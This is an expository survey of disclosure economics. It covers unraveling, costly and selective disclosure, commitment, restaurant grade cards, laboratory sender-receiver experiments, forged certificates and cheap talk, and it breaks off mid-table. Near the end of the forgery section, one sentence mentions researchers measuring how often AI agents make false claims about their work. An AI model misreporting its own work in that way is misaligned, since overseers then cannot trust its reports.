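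Bertomeu and colleagues treat both models as special cases of one in which the cost of disclosure varies between managers and only the manager knows her own. If the cost is the same for everyone, this is Verrecchia's model. If it is zero with probability p and infinite otherwise, this is Dye's, since a manager with an infinite cost can't disclose, just like a manager without evidence.

In this wider model, every manager can disclose even when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common belief. Suppose disclosure costs a tenth of the firm's value. For any price of silence P above zero, managers prefer silence if their firms are worth less than P/0.9. Those firms are worth only about 0.56P on average, so investors would be overpaying. The price of silence therefore has to fall to zero, and every manager discloses. A fixed cost of 0.05 does keep some managers silent, because a firm worth 0.03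 would lose money by disclosing. In general, full disclosure is possible whenever the cost never exceeds the value of the firm.

Managers may also all disclose despite a fixed cost if terrible outcomes are common enough. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with a Laplace distribution, which makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does. Wherever the cutoff is, the silent firms are worth on average at least 1 less than the firm at the cutoff. If disclosure costs less than 1, a manager at any proposed cutoff would rather pay than be mistaken for one of them, so no cutoff is stable.

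The same paper describes a strange way for a manager to prove that she has no evidence. She publicly wastes an amount equal to the average value of all firms, which is 0.5 in the uniform example. Investors then pay 0.5 for her firm, which leaves her with nothing. A manager who has evidence won't copy her, because she can disclose it and receive the full value of her firm. If investors pay nothing for the firm of a manager who stays silent and wastes less, every manager who has evidence discloses it. The authors doubt that managers would settle on this arrangement, since those without evidence would do better under one where they stayed silent without wasting money.

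The simple models also predict that no firm ever discloses news worse than the cutoff, but firms often do. Bertomeu and colleagues studied managers' earnings forecasts over 19,060 firm-years. The average forecast beat analysts' expectations by 0.21 standard deviations, but many forecasts were bad. If disclosure costs differ between managers, one with a low cost may disclose news that another would hide. The estimated cost averaged 1.8 standard deviations of the earnings surprise and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

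If costs follow a bell curve, as the authors assume, a spread that wide implies that about a third of firms benefit from disclosing for reasons other than the share price. "Cost" here covers everything that makes a manager more or less willing to disclose, so the good fit doesn't show why a manager discloses or stays silent. The estimates also depend on the assumption that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news.

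*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, a second paper by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), examines investors who misread some of what firms publish. The weakest firm that discloses benefits because investors partly confuse it with better ones, and this benefit can outweigh the cost of disclosure. If the disclosure cost and the noise in investors' reading each equal one standard deviation of firm value, every firm discloses.

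At higher costs there are two equilibria, and in one of them a further rise in cost leads to more disclosure. In that equilibrium only the worst firms are silent, so silence carries a heavy penalty. A firm at the cutoff will pay a higher cost only if the penalty is heavier, which requires the silent group to be even smaller and worse. When the obstacle is uncertainty about whether the manager has evidence, the authors find a single equilibrium, in which more noise leads to more disclosure.

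### Showing the best few

So far the manager has had one piece of evidence or none. Hyun Song Shin (2003) studied a manager who may have many pieces, each good or bad, and who can choose which to show.

Suppose a firm has ten independent projects, each equally likely to succeed or fail, and the manager learns the outcome of each with probability p. She reports only the successes she knows about. A project goes unreported if it failed, which has probability 1/2, or if it succeeded without her knowing, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The chance that an unreported project succeeded is therefore (1 − p)/(2 − p).

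If she reports four successes and p is 0.5, each of the other six projects has a one-in-three chance of having succeeded, so investors should expect six successes in all. If p is 0.9, the chance is only one in eleven, and they should expect about 4.5. Investors should therefore expect fewer successes from the same report when the manager probably knows more. She still gains by reporting each success and would lose by reporting a failure, because investors give every unreported project some chance of success.

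Investors in this example know that there are ten projects, but the investors in Jiang's hedge fund don't know how many weeks the full record covers. Jiang finds that the manager still shows some early weeks that hurt her average. In this model, investors judge a record by the number of good weeks minus the number of bad ones. Suppose the weeks were bad, good, bad, good and good, with the oldest first. The last two weeks alone give a margin of 2, and so do the last four. In equilibrium the manager shows at least four, including a bad one. Investors treat the longer record as better evidence because a fund that had traded for only two weeks could not have produced it.

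*Not Only What But also When* extends Dye's model to a manager who may receive two pieces of news over two periods and can disclose any of it in either period. According to Jiang, its main finding is that investors interpret later disclosures more favorably, even though when the news arrives is unrelated to the firm's value.

### Gambling when failures can be hidden

In all these models the firm's value is fixed before the manager decides what to show. But managers also choose projects, and a manager who can hide a failure may choose differently from one who can't. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) studied this in *Disclosure and Choice*, where investors can't see which project the manager chose and don't see its result until later.

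Their example has two projects. The safe one always yields 4. The gamble yields 6 or 0 with equal probability, so it is worth 3 on average. The manager cares only about how much investors think her project is worth. Suppose she has evidence of the result 40% of the time.

If investors expect the manager to choose the safe project, they will value a silent manager's project at 4. She can then secretly take the gamble, showing any evidence of a 6 and hiding any evidence of a 0. When she stays silent, investors still believe the project is worth 4. Her average payoff is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4, which is more than the 4 she would get from the safe project, so investors can't sensibly expect her to choose it.

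In the only equilibrium, the manager takes the gamble and investors know it. When she stays silent, they value the project at 2.25. Her average payoff is 3, the true average value of the gamble. She would like to promise to choose the safe project, but nobody would believe her. She would be better off if she had no control over what investors saw.

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a manager who cares only about investors' beliefs can lose up to half of the first-best payoff, which is the average value of the best project available. The proof that she can't lose more than half takes three steps.

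1. Hiding results can raise the expected payoff from a project by at most the price of silence. If she prefers a project F to the best one, then the average value of F plus the price of silence must be at least as large as the average value of the best project.
2. The price of silence is never above her equilibrium payoff, because she can always stay silent.
3. If F is the worst project she ever chooses, its average value is no higher than her equilibrium payoff either. So twice that payoff is at least the first-best payoff.

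Long shots can cause losses of close to half the achievable value. Suppose a gamble pays 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. Suppose also that the manager has only a 1% chance of obtaining evidence. In equilibrium she can prefer this gamble to a sure 1.98. Either project is priced at about 0.99 if she shows no evidence, and the very small chance of proving a payoff of 100 is worth slightly more to her than the 1% chance of proving 1.98.

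The result changes when a rival can also disclose evidence. If only the rival has evidence and he wants investors to think badly of the project, he will reveal failures and hide successes. The manager then becomes too cautious, and the guarantee of half the first-best payoff no longer holds. When she and the rival are equally likely to have evidence, the two distortions cancel and she picks the best project.

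### Does a rule fixed in advance help?

Silence protects managers with bad evidence, so a principal might want to announce in advance how he will treat silence. Suppose a dean wants to pay a professor exactly what she is worth on the job market, while she wants as much as possible. With probability 1/2 she has no evidence of her value and is worth 60. Otherwise she is equally likely to have good evidence and be worth 90, or to have bad evidence and be worth 30.

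The professor with good evidence shows it and gets 90. The other two types are silent, and without a rule fixed in advance, the dean pays them their average value:

(1/2 × 60 + 1/4 × 30) / (3/4) = 50

Now suppose the dean can commit to any pay scale. He would like to pay 60 for silence and 30 for bad evidence, but then nobody would show bad evidence, because a professor who has it can stay silent and get whatever silence pays. The table gives the dean's error as the squared gap between pay and value, averaged over all professors.

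| Pay for silence | Gap for a professor without evidence | Gap for a professor with bad evidence | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −30 | 0 | 450 |
| 40 | −20 | +10 | 225 |
| 50 | −10 | +20 | 150 |
| 60 | 0 | +30 | 225 |

The best he can do is pay 50, which he would have paid anyway. Assuming the worst about silence, as in the first row, is the poorest choice here because it underpays the many professors who have nothing to show. Paying more than 50 for bad evidence would persuade professors to reveal it, but he would then overpay them even more.

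Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry (2017) proved that commitment adds nothing in a broad class of such games. Their result requires that the sender want a higher reward whatever her type, and that she be able to show all her evidence. If one type can imitate a second and the second can imitate a third, the first must also be able to imitate the third. Finally, the receiver's best response to a mixture of types must lie between his best responses to each of them, a condition called *betweenness*. The dean meets this condition because he pays 50 to a group whose members are worth 30 and 60.

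They also consider only *truth-leaning* equilibria, in which the sender shows all her evidence whenever she loses nothing by it, and the receiver takes unexpected disclosures at face value. Without this restriction, there can be equilibria that are worse for the receiver. For example, Jiang's fund manager might never show any returns because investors would assume that any record she showed had a terrible beginning. A receiver in such an equilibrium would gain from being able to commit.

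Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied receivers who can only accept or refuse a request. In their 2004 model, the listener can check one of two facts about the request. In their 2006 model, the speaker chooses one of the statements available to her in the true state of the world, and the listener decides in advance which ones will persuade him. They proved in 2006 that the listener's best rule needs no randomness and that he would still want to follow it after hearing the speaker. Commitment may still help him reach the right equilibrium, as it would have helped the yes-or-no buyer in the last section.

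Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) extended the result to a principal who faces several people, such as a company head who must give one budget to one of several divisions. The head can estimate each division's value separately, treating silence much as the dean does, and give the budget to the one with the highest estimate. Under the paper's assumptions, he gains nothing by committing to a rule or by deciding at random.

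These results take the sender's type as given, so they don't apply to a manager who chooses between a safe project and a gamble. Suppose an employer commits to a reward w for silence and pays the proven value when the manager shows evidence. If she has evidence, she gets 4 from the safe project and an average of 3 + w/2 from the gamble, so she picks the safe project if w is below 2. Without commitment, the employer couldn't keep w that low, because if he expected her to pick the safe project, he would know that a silent manager had produced 4. Committing to a low reward for silence helps here because it changes which project the manager chooses, before there is any evidence to hide.

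Commitment can also matter when betweenness fails. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) describes a centrist incumbent who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing policy would be better. Each is equally likely to be better, and he can prove which one is or say nothing. The voter gets 1 from electing the challenger with the better policy, 0 from electing the other challenger, and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. She votes him out if she learns which policy is better and keeps him if she learns nothing.

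In one equilibrium he reveals everything, but this requires the voter to treat silence as strong evidence for one particular side, although he would have the same reason to be silent in either case. Gieczewski and Titova reject an equilibrium if some group of types could announce a joint change of plan that benefits all of them once the receiver correctly understands who is joining. This equilibrium fails their test because both types can announce that they will say nothing, and the incumbent is then reelected. A voter who could commit to a rule would gain up to 0.1 by making him reveal the truth.

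The dean's 50 passes the test, because Gieczewski and Titova prove that every truth-leaning outcome in the games studied by Hart, Kremer and Perry is also coalition-proof. The choice of test matters more where disclosure is costly. Bertomeu and colleagues apply a related test to their random-cost model and find that it always selects the equilibrium in which silence leads to the highest price. Full disclosure fails that test whenever an equilibrium with some silence exists.

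### Making it known that evidence exists

In Dye's model, the manager discloses more of her evidence when investors are more certain that she has it. As p rises toward 1, the cutoff falls toward 0 and the result of the last section returns. But even a small doubt lets her hide a surprising amount of bad news. When investors are 99% sure that she has evidence, she still hides the worst 9% of results. To get that down to 1%, they must be about 99.99% sure. When investors are nearly certain, halving the share of evidence that managers hide requires cutting investors' doubt to about a quarter of its previous level.

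If p, the probability that a manager has evidence, starts low, a small increase in it may raise the share of managers who hide something. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, each manager who has evidence is less likely to hide it, but more managers have evidence to hide. The share of all managers who are hiding something rises from 21% to 25%, and falls only if p rises further.

The losses from gambling can also rise and then fall as p increases. Suppose the true result counts for a quarter of the manager's payoff and investors' beliefs for the rest. According to a formula from Ben-Porath and colleagues, she is guaranteed at least 83% of the first-best payoff when p is 0.1, but only 75% when p is 1/3. That minimum then rises to 93% when p is 0.9 and 100% when p is 1.

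Paying people to look for evidence can raise p. *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) models a buyer who hires an expert to find proof of which of two claims is true, for example whether a task belongs in a test of AI systems. The expert can hide proof but can't fabricate it, and the buyer commits to paying only for proof. If searching takes little effort, he should offer the same reward for proof of either claim. The expert then searches hard for proof of whichever claim she thinks more likely, and her failure to find it becomes informative.

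Suppose a manager is 70% confident in a claim. If her search would find existing proof half the time, finding nothing lowers her confidence to 54%. If it would find the proof 90% of the time, her confidence falls to 19%. Paying for proof gives her no reason to hide what she finds.

Raising p hurts people who really have no evidence, because it makes silence more suspicious. If nine professors in ten had evidence, half of it good and half bad, the dean would pay about 35 for silence instead of 50, even though a professor with no evidence would still be worth 60.

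A principal can avoid this if he can learn whether evidence exists without seeing its contents. A dean might learn from the review office which professors were reviewed that year. He could then pay 60 to those who were not and assume the worst about those who were but won't show their reviews. Professors would gain nothing by hiding bad reviews, and nobody would lose pay for not having been reviewed. Numbered records, like the inspector's certificates, serve the same purpose.

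## Restaurant grades and laboratory games: do people treat silence as bad news?

Before 1998, Los Angeles County inspected restaurants but did not require owners to show customers the results. If unraveling had worked, diners would have been suspicious of restaurants that didn't show their results, and this would have pushed owners to show them anyway. That doesn't seem to have happened. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reports that a restaurant's revenue in those years did not vary with its hygiene score.

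### Grade cards in the window

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a card with their hygiene grade. The rule took effect on 16 January 1998, but the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to adopt it. In cities that hadn't adopted it, inspectors issued the same card, but restaurant owners could choose whether to display it.

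Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Diners also began to respond to hygiene, and a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

Hygiene improved nearly as much where display was voluntary as where it was mandatory, though the small difference was statistically significant. This is roughly what the unraveling result predicts, since owners who expect diners to distrust a missing card have the same reason to clean up as owners who must display one. But Jin and Leslie point out that owners in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become mandatory soon. By the end of 1998, 80% of the restaurants in the sample were in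 cities that had made it mandatory. The data cover inspections, revenue and hospital admissions, but not which owners displayed their cards, so they can't show directly whether only the worst restaurants withheld their grades.

### Did the cards prevent illness?

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since the hospital result was published. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the result in support of grading in 61% of the adoption debates the paper identified.

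Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of a grading system they had designed for Seattle and the surrounding county. They found that admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, and wondered why the fall in Los Angeles had been so clear. They reproduced the original result, then extended the data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009.

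In the longer series, food-related admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the cards arrived. Southern California had just been through the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. Because the rest of California was less affected, Los Angeles would have improved relative to it even without the cards. As a *placebo test*, Ho and colleagues applied the same analysis to Southern California counties that had not introduced grading, and found nearly identical "effects".

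Ho and colleagues also objected to the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had compared food-related illness with other digestive illness so that they wouldn't mistake a general change in hospital use for an effect of the cards. But their equation assumed that the two kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

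Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defended their conclusion but narrowed it. They found that admissions fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and Northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested this might be because the cards also improved hygiene in neighboring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the reply still used only data from 1995 to 1999 and so missed the outbreak's peak. They reported that adding two earlier years removed any evidence of an effect on admissions.

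The critics have the stronger argument, because benefits spreading from Los Angeles after January 1998 can't explain a decline that began in 1994. The 20% figure should no longer count as evidence that grading prevents illness.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the dispute over the hospital figures makes it harder to say how much of the 5% rise in scores came from better hygiene. Inspectors may have graded more leniently once the grades were public, and Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to argue that kitchens really were cleaner. The revenue finding, which doesn't depend on hospital data, bears most directly on how customers treat silence, because it shows that they responded to hygiene only when they saw grades.

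### Salad dressing and the silent A

Alan Mathios (2000) found a similar pattern in American supermarkets, in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*. He used checkout data on salad dressings from before and after a federal law made nutrition labels compulsory on most packaged foods. Before the law, every low-fat dressing carried a label, but most higher-fat dressings did not, although some contained much more fat than others. Once all dressings had to carry labels, sales of the fattiest ones fell significantly.

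If unraveling had been complete, only the fattiest dressings would have lacked labels, and shoppers would have learned nothing new from a label on them. The fall in sales shows that shoppers had underestimated the fat in these dressings, but it doesn't show that they were naive. Suppose that unlabeled dressings contained 12, 16 or 20 grams of fat per serving, in equal numbers, and shoppers correctly believed that the average was 16. A compulsory label would still hurt sales of the dressings with 20 grams. Sales figures don't measure beliefs, so they can't show whether people are too optimistic about senders who stay silent. Testing that requires comparing what people believe about those senders with the senders' true average.

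Even sellers with the best quality can stay silent. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary restaurant grade cards, with grades from A to D. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants posted their grades online after only 58% of later inspections. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones.

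Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is a mixture of signaling and *countersignaling*, which means showing confidence by not bothering to prove one's quality. Countersignaling can work only if customers have some other way to judge quality. Customers are unlikely to mistake a restaurant with a fine reputation for a D if it posts nothing, but a lesser-known restaurant that barely earned its A needs to post its grade. A diner who assumed the worst about every missing grade would sometimes avoid the cleanest restaurants.

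### Silence in the laboratory

A laboratory game can remove most of these complications. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, gave each sender a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not report a false number. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Disclosure was free and receivers knew that every sender had a number to show, so the theory predicts that a silent sender has a 1.

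Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones, so unraveling was incomplete. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected of each other. Senders who expected receivers to guess generously when no number was shown withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on the accuracy of their guesses.

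The process stops early if receivers guess a little too high when a sender is silent. Suppose their average guess is 2.3. A sender with a 2 then does better to stay silent, while one with a 3 still discloses. If 1s and 2s are equally common and all of them stay silent, their true average is 1.5, so receivers are overestimating by 0.8. A sender with a 2 who predicts the receivers' guesses correctly will therefore stay silent even if she understands the game.

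### Choosing the best few of fifty

Each sender in that game had one number, so she could hide bad news only by saying nothing. A sender with many pieces of evidence can instead hide the bad ones by filling all the space she has with good ones. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of withholding in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University.

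In each round an urn was red or yellow with equal probability. Both urns held balls marked A, B, C or D, in these proportions:

| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the color of the urn and a random draw of N balls from it. She could show the receiver up to K of them, but could not show a ball she hadn't drawn. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more when this probability was higher, whatever the true color. Both players knew N and K. Each student kept the same role for 30 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last 15 rounds.

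In Farina and colleagues' benchmark equilibrium, which follows Milgrom's model of a buyer with limited attention, the sender shows her K best balls. How strong the evidence from a ball is therefore depends on how many she drew. If she drew one ball and it is an A, the urn is red with probability 45/(45 + 10), or 82%. If she drew 50 and shows her best, an A is almost no evidence that the urn is red, because 50 draws from a yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time. The receiver should then report a probability of about 50% that the urn is red.

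Receivers partly understood this. Their average guess after a single A was 82% when the sender had drawn one ball and 64% when she had drawn 50, but it should have fallen much further if they were facing a fully selective sender.

The table gives the main results. The fourth column shows how far receivers' guesses exceeded the best guess given senders' actual behavior. *Informativeness* is the correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess, so 0 means the receiver learned nothing and 1 means the guess tracked the color perfectly.

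| Balls drawn (N) | Balls she may show (K) | Share of K shown | Overestimate, in points | Predicted informativeness | Actual informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 6.6 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 11.7 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 10.0 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 5.3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 3 | 97% | 12.1 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

When the sender could show every ball she had drawn, she often hid some. In theory, a sender with one ball would hide it only if it was a D, so senders should have shown at least 78% of the balls actually drawn. They showed 66%. When the sender had ten or 50 balls to choose from, she almost always showed as many as she was allowed, so a skeptical receiver rarely had any silence to notice.

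Giving the sender more balls to choose from can make her message more informative, up to a point. A sender who draws ten balls and may show three has three As to show 90% of the time if the urn is red but only 7% of the time if it is yellow, so three As are strong evidence of a red urn. If she draws 50, she has three As 89% of the time even when the urn is yellow, so they are weak evidence. This is why the predicted informativeness with K = 3 rises from 0.69 to 0.84 and then falls to 0.22. Senders' messages followed the same pattern, but receivers learned little more from ten balls than from three because their mistakes offset most of the gain.

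Receivers made errors of similar size about silence and about hand-picked evidence. They guessed 9.9 points too high after silence in the one-ball game and 14.6 points too high after silence in the three-ball game. When senders could choose from 10 or 50 balls and filled every available place, receivers' guesses were off by 4.7 to 11.6 points. Senders with many balls were almost never silent, so choosing the best evidence caused more error overall than hiding bad evidence through silence.

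Some senders were more honest than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues grouped senders by behavior and, in every treatment, found a minority they call *deception-averse*. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they held back high letters that would have misled the receiver, and often showed their worst. In the treatment where senders showed three of 50 balls, they made up 17% of senders and earned about 51 points per round, compared with 65 for those who played close to the equilibrium.

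They help explain why actual informativeness with one ball out of 50 was 0.23 instead of the predicted 0.06. They also make silence harder to interpret, because a sender with a yellow urn and a lucky A may say nothing out of honesty.

### Telling the explanations apart

A seller's silence outside the laboratory has at least four possible explanations. Disclosure may cost money, or customers may not know whether the seller has any evidence. Customers may also be too naive to treat silence as bad news, or sellers may think they are. In the first two cases, which the last section described, customers make no mistake.

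In the laboratory games, showing evidence was free and receivers knew it existed. Senders still withheld it, so incomplete disclosure can occur without disclosure costs or doubt about whether the evidence exists. Both may still matter in markets.

Feedback can also help separate the explanations. A receiver who learns what silent senders were hiding should become less naive, but learning won't lower a cost of disclosure. Repeated feedback made a difference in Jin and colleagues' study. In the urn experiment, however, receivers learned the urn's color and saw all the sender's balls after every round, and they still overestimated silent senders in the last 15 rounds. Receivers may have found it harder to learn there, because a silent sender sometimes had a red urn and a generous guess sometimes turned out well.

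*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* separates the effect of receivers' naivety from the effect of senders expecting it by comparing senders who can disclose one attribute of a product with senders who can disclose two. Senders with two attributes revealed more bad news. They expected a receiver who saw only one attribute to be especially suspicious about the missing one, but receivers did not become more skeptical. Senders' disclosures therefore depended on their expectations of receivers, even when those expectations were wrong, and some senders gave up an advantage they could have kept.

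Farina and colleagues show that one kind of naivety could produce both errors in their data. In their model, a fixed share of receivers take whatever they see at face value, and the rest reason correctly. The naive receivers treat three As out of 50 as if the sender had drawn only three balls, and they learn nothing from silence. The model reproduces how receivers' errors varied across treatments. This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by measuring which receivers were naive.

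### Should the law require disclosure?

The experiments undermine Grossman's conclusion, even in conditions that favor it, that free disclosure makes disclosure laws unnecessary. Receivers judged silence too generously, and senders knew this and kept bad news hidden. In Mathios's study, shoppers changed what they bought once labels became compulsory, so the missing information had mattered to them. A legal requirement also spares customers from reasoning about a seller's motives, which many receivers in the experiments did wrongly.

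The case for leaving disclosure to the market rests partly on evidence from Los Angeles County, where hygiene improved almost as much in cities that made posting grades voluntary as in those that required it. Jin and Leslie, quoted by Ho and colleagues, thought it remarkable that a standard format could be enough to take restaurants from no disclosure to potentially full disclosure. On this view, the government should make quality easy to prove and let owners decide whether to prove it. The case is weaker because a mandate was expected in the voluntary cities, and because 42% of inspections in Maricopa County did not lead to a posted grade even though the county issued a standard card.

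Reputation can also partly substitute for disclosure. An article in the magazine *Choices* reports that chain restaurants in Los Angeles had better hygiene on average than independent ones before the cards existed. A diner who gets sick at one branch may avoid the others, so the chain has a reason to keep them all clean. Franchised branches were less clean than those the chain owned, which suggests that the incentive weakens when the person running the kitchen bears only part of the damage to the chain's reputation.

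Mandatory disclosure can also do harm. Farina and colleagues cite a 2003 study of report cards for heart surgery, which found that hospitals and surgeons responded by avoiding high-risk patients, and that the sickest patients had worse results. In Farina and colleagues' game, a mandate would stop some senders from hiding bad balls, but it would also stop deception-averse senders from withholding misleading good ones. They simulated a rule that forced every sender in the one-ball game to show her ball. Informativeness stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept responding as before, and rose only to 0.34 if receivers' guesses became correct on average because they no longer had to interpret silence.

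This small gain comes from a game in which one ball gives limited evidence about the urn, and 18% of senders were deception-averse. Farina and colleagues note that a mandate would help more if fewer senders were deception-averse. A hygiene grade also gives diners more direct evidence of what they want to know. The simulation is a reason to expect less from mandates where evidence is noisy, but it gives little reason to oppose requiring a restaurant to display its latest grade.

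A rule that requires senders to show K pieces of evidence has almost no effect when they have many more to choose from, because they already show K. The rule has to specify which pieces. For example, an employer can ask every applicant for the same details of their last job instead of letting each pick a success to describe. Even this can backfire, because when senders had three balls to show, receivers learned more if the senders chose them from ten draws than if they had only three. Asking for more evidence from the same supply, such as two letters of recommendation instead of one, always helps a receiver who has time to read it.

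A VoxEU column instead proposes helping customers understand what silence means. That could work for a missing grade card, which customers can notice. It would help less with a folder of hand-picked successes, because customers would also need to know how many failures the sender could have left out.

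## A certificate that anyone can print: what forging does to disclosure

So far, every document a sender showed was genuine, even if she had picked it to mislead. Now suppose some sellers can forge. As in the unraveling example, quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, and the buyer pays the quality he expects. At each quality, a share f of sellers can print a certificate for any quality at no cost. The rest are honest, meaning they can show only their true certificate or nothing. The buyer knows f but can't tell a forged certificate from a genuine one.

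With 100 sellers, 20 of each quality, and f equal to 0.1, there are ten forgers, two of each quality. All ten show a "5" because it fetches the highest price. The 18 honest sellers with quality 5 also show one, so the buyer sees 28 of these certificates. The honest sellers' products have a total quality of 90 and the forgers' products 30, so a "5" is worth 120/28, or about 4.29. A "4" is still worth 4, because nobody forges one.

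Only one seller in ten is a forger, but more than a quarter of the "5" certificates (8 of 28) are false, because every forger chooses a "5".

While every forger shows a "5", its price is

5(1 + 2f) / (1 + 4f)

The value of a "5" certificate falls to 4 when f reaches 1/6. Above that, some forgers do better by printing a "4", so forgers divide between the two certificates until both are worth the same. At f = 0.5 there are 50 forgers, ten honest sellers with quality 4 and ten with quality 5. The 70 products have a total quality of 150 + 40 + 50 = 240, so either certificate is worth 240/70, or about 3.43. If forgers of every quality divide in the same proportions, about 37 of them show a "5" and 13 show a "4".

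At f = 1, every seller can forge. If one certificate were worth more than another, every seller would print the more valuable one, so all the certificates in use must be worth the same. Average quality is 3, so each certificate is worth 3, the price the buyer would pay without certificates.

| Share of forgers, f | Price of a "5" | Price of a "4" | Price of a "3" | Buyer's average squared error |
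|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.29 | 4 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 1/6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The last column gives the squared gap between price and true quality, averaged over all sellers. This error would be 2 for a buyer with no information, so forgery by a tenth of sellers removes 23% of the information the certificates could have provided.

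Unflattering certificates are much more credible. As long as f is below 1, a "4" or a "5" is worth more than 3, so no forger prints a "3" or a "2", and a buyer who sees one can believe it.

### Who pays

A buyer who knows f breaks even, because he pays what the products are worth on average, but an honest seller with quality 5 gets less than her product is worth. At f = 0.1 she gets 4.29, and the 18 such sellers together lose about 12.9, which is exactly what the ten forgers gain as a group. At f = 0.5 she loses 1.57, and honest sellers with quality 4 lose 0.57 each.

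A buyer who doesn't know about the forgers pays 5 for every "5" and bears the loss. Once he finds out, the honest sellers bear it instead.

Forgers also lower each other's prices, so each would prefer to be the only one. A forger with quality 1 sells for 4.29 when f is 0.1 but for only 3 when everyone forges.

Forging can also harm production. When f is at least 1/6, qualities 4 and 5 sell for the same price, so an honest seller has no reason to make quality 5 if it costs more to produce.

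### Why suspicion doesn't help

Pricing each message at the lowest quality of any seller who could have sent it worked in the original example because good sellers had something better to show. If the buyer applies the same policy when f is 0.1, he offers 1 for every certificate, because a forger with quality 1 could have printed any of them. A seller with a true 5 can't respond by showing more, because a forger can copy whatever she shows. The buyer therefore learns nothing from the certificates. His offer is also too low for a "5", since the sellers who show one have an average quality of 4.29. Bayes' rule justifies a discount of at most 0.71, which he has to apply equally to true and false certificates.

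Changing how the buyer treats silent sellers doesn't help either. For any f below 1, the only sellers with nothing to gain from showing a certificate are honest ones with quality 1, so the buyer already pays silent sellers the lowest possible amount. Paying them more would only let honest sellers with low quality hide again. Forgers always show a certificate, so they aren't affected by what the buyer believes about silent sellers, and they wouldn't be affected by a law requiring every seller to show one.

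Skepticism therefore gets the receiver more evidence when senders can only withhold it, but when they can forge it, he gets the same documents as before and believes them less.

Committing to a price list in advance wouldn't help a buyer either if everyone can forge, because every seller would choose the message that earns the highest price. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that in other settings a receiver who can commit to a rule can generally bring about more outcomes than one who can't.

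Information from outside the certificate does help. Suppose the buyer can ask the issuer whether a certificate is genuine, and a seller he catches forging sells nothing. If he checks a share c of certificates, a seller with quality 1 can expect 5(1 − c) from forging a "5", compared with the 1 she would get honestly. He has to check 80% of certificates to deter her. A seller with quality 4 has more to lose, so checking 20% deters her. If a caught forger also has to pay a fine of 35, checking 10% deters everyone.

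The buyer needs to know f even to work out the right discount, and he can't learn it just by looking at certificates he can't tell apart. He has to compare a sample of them with the truth, as researchers do when they measure how often AI agents make false claims about their work.

### What free talk can still convey

When everyone can forge for free, all messages are soft, and economists call this kind of communication *cheap talk*. Sobel (2007) writes this condition in *Cheap Talk* as M(t) = M, meaning that every type has the same set of messages. The certificates became worthless under these conditions, but cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides want similar enough things.

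The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its best-known example, the sender's type is spread evenly over a range, the receiver wants his action to match the type, and the sender wants a somewhat higher action. The manager who asked head office for a budget fits this example if she has no documents to prove her need.

Suppose her division's need is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $15 million, and she always wants $0.75 million more than it needs. If head office believed exact figures, she would overstate the need by $0.75 million. Head office would expect this and subtract it, so she would add more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. But she can still credibly report which of three broad ranges the need falls in.

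| What she says | Her true need, $ million | Grant, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| "Medium" | 2 to 7 | 4.5 |
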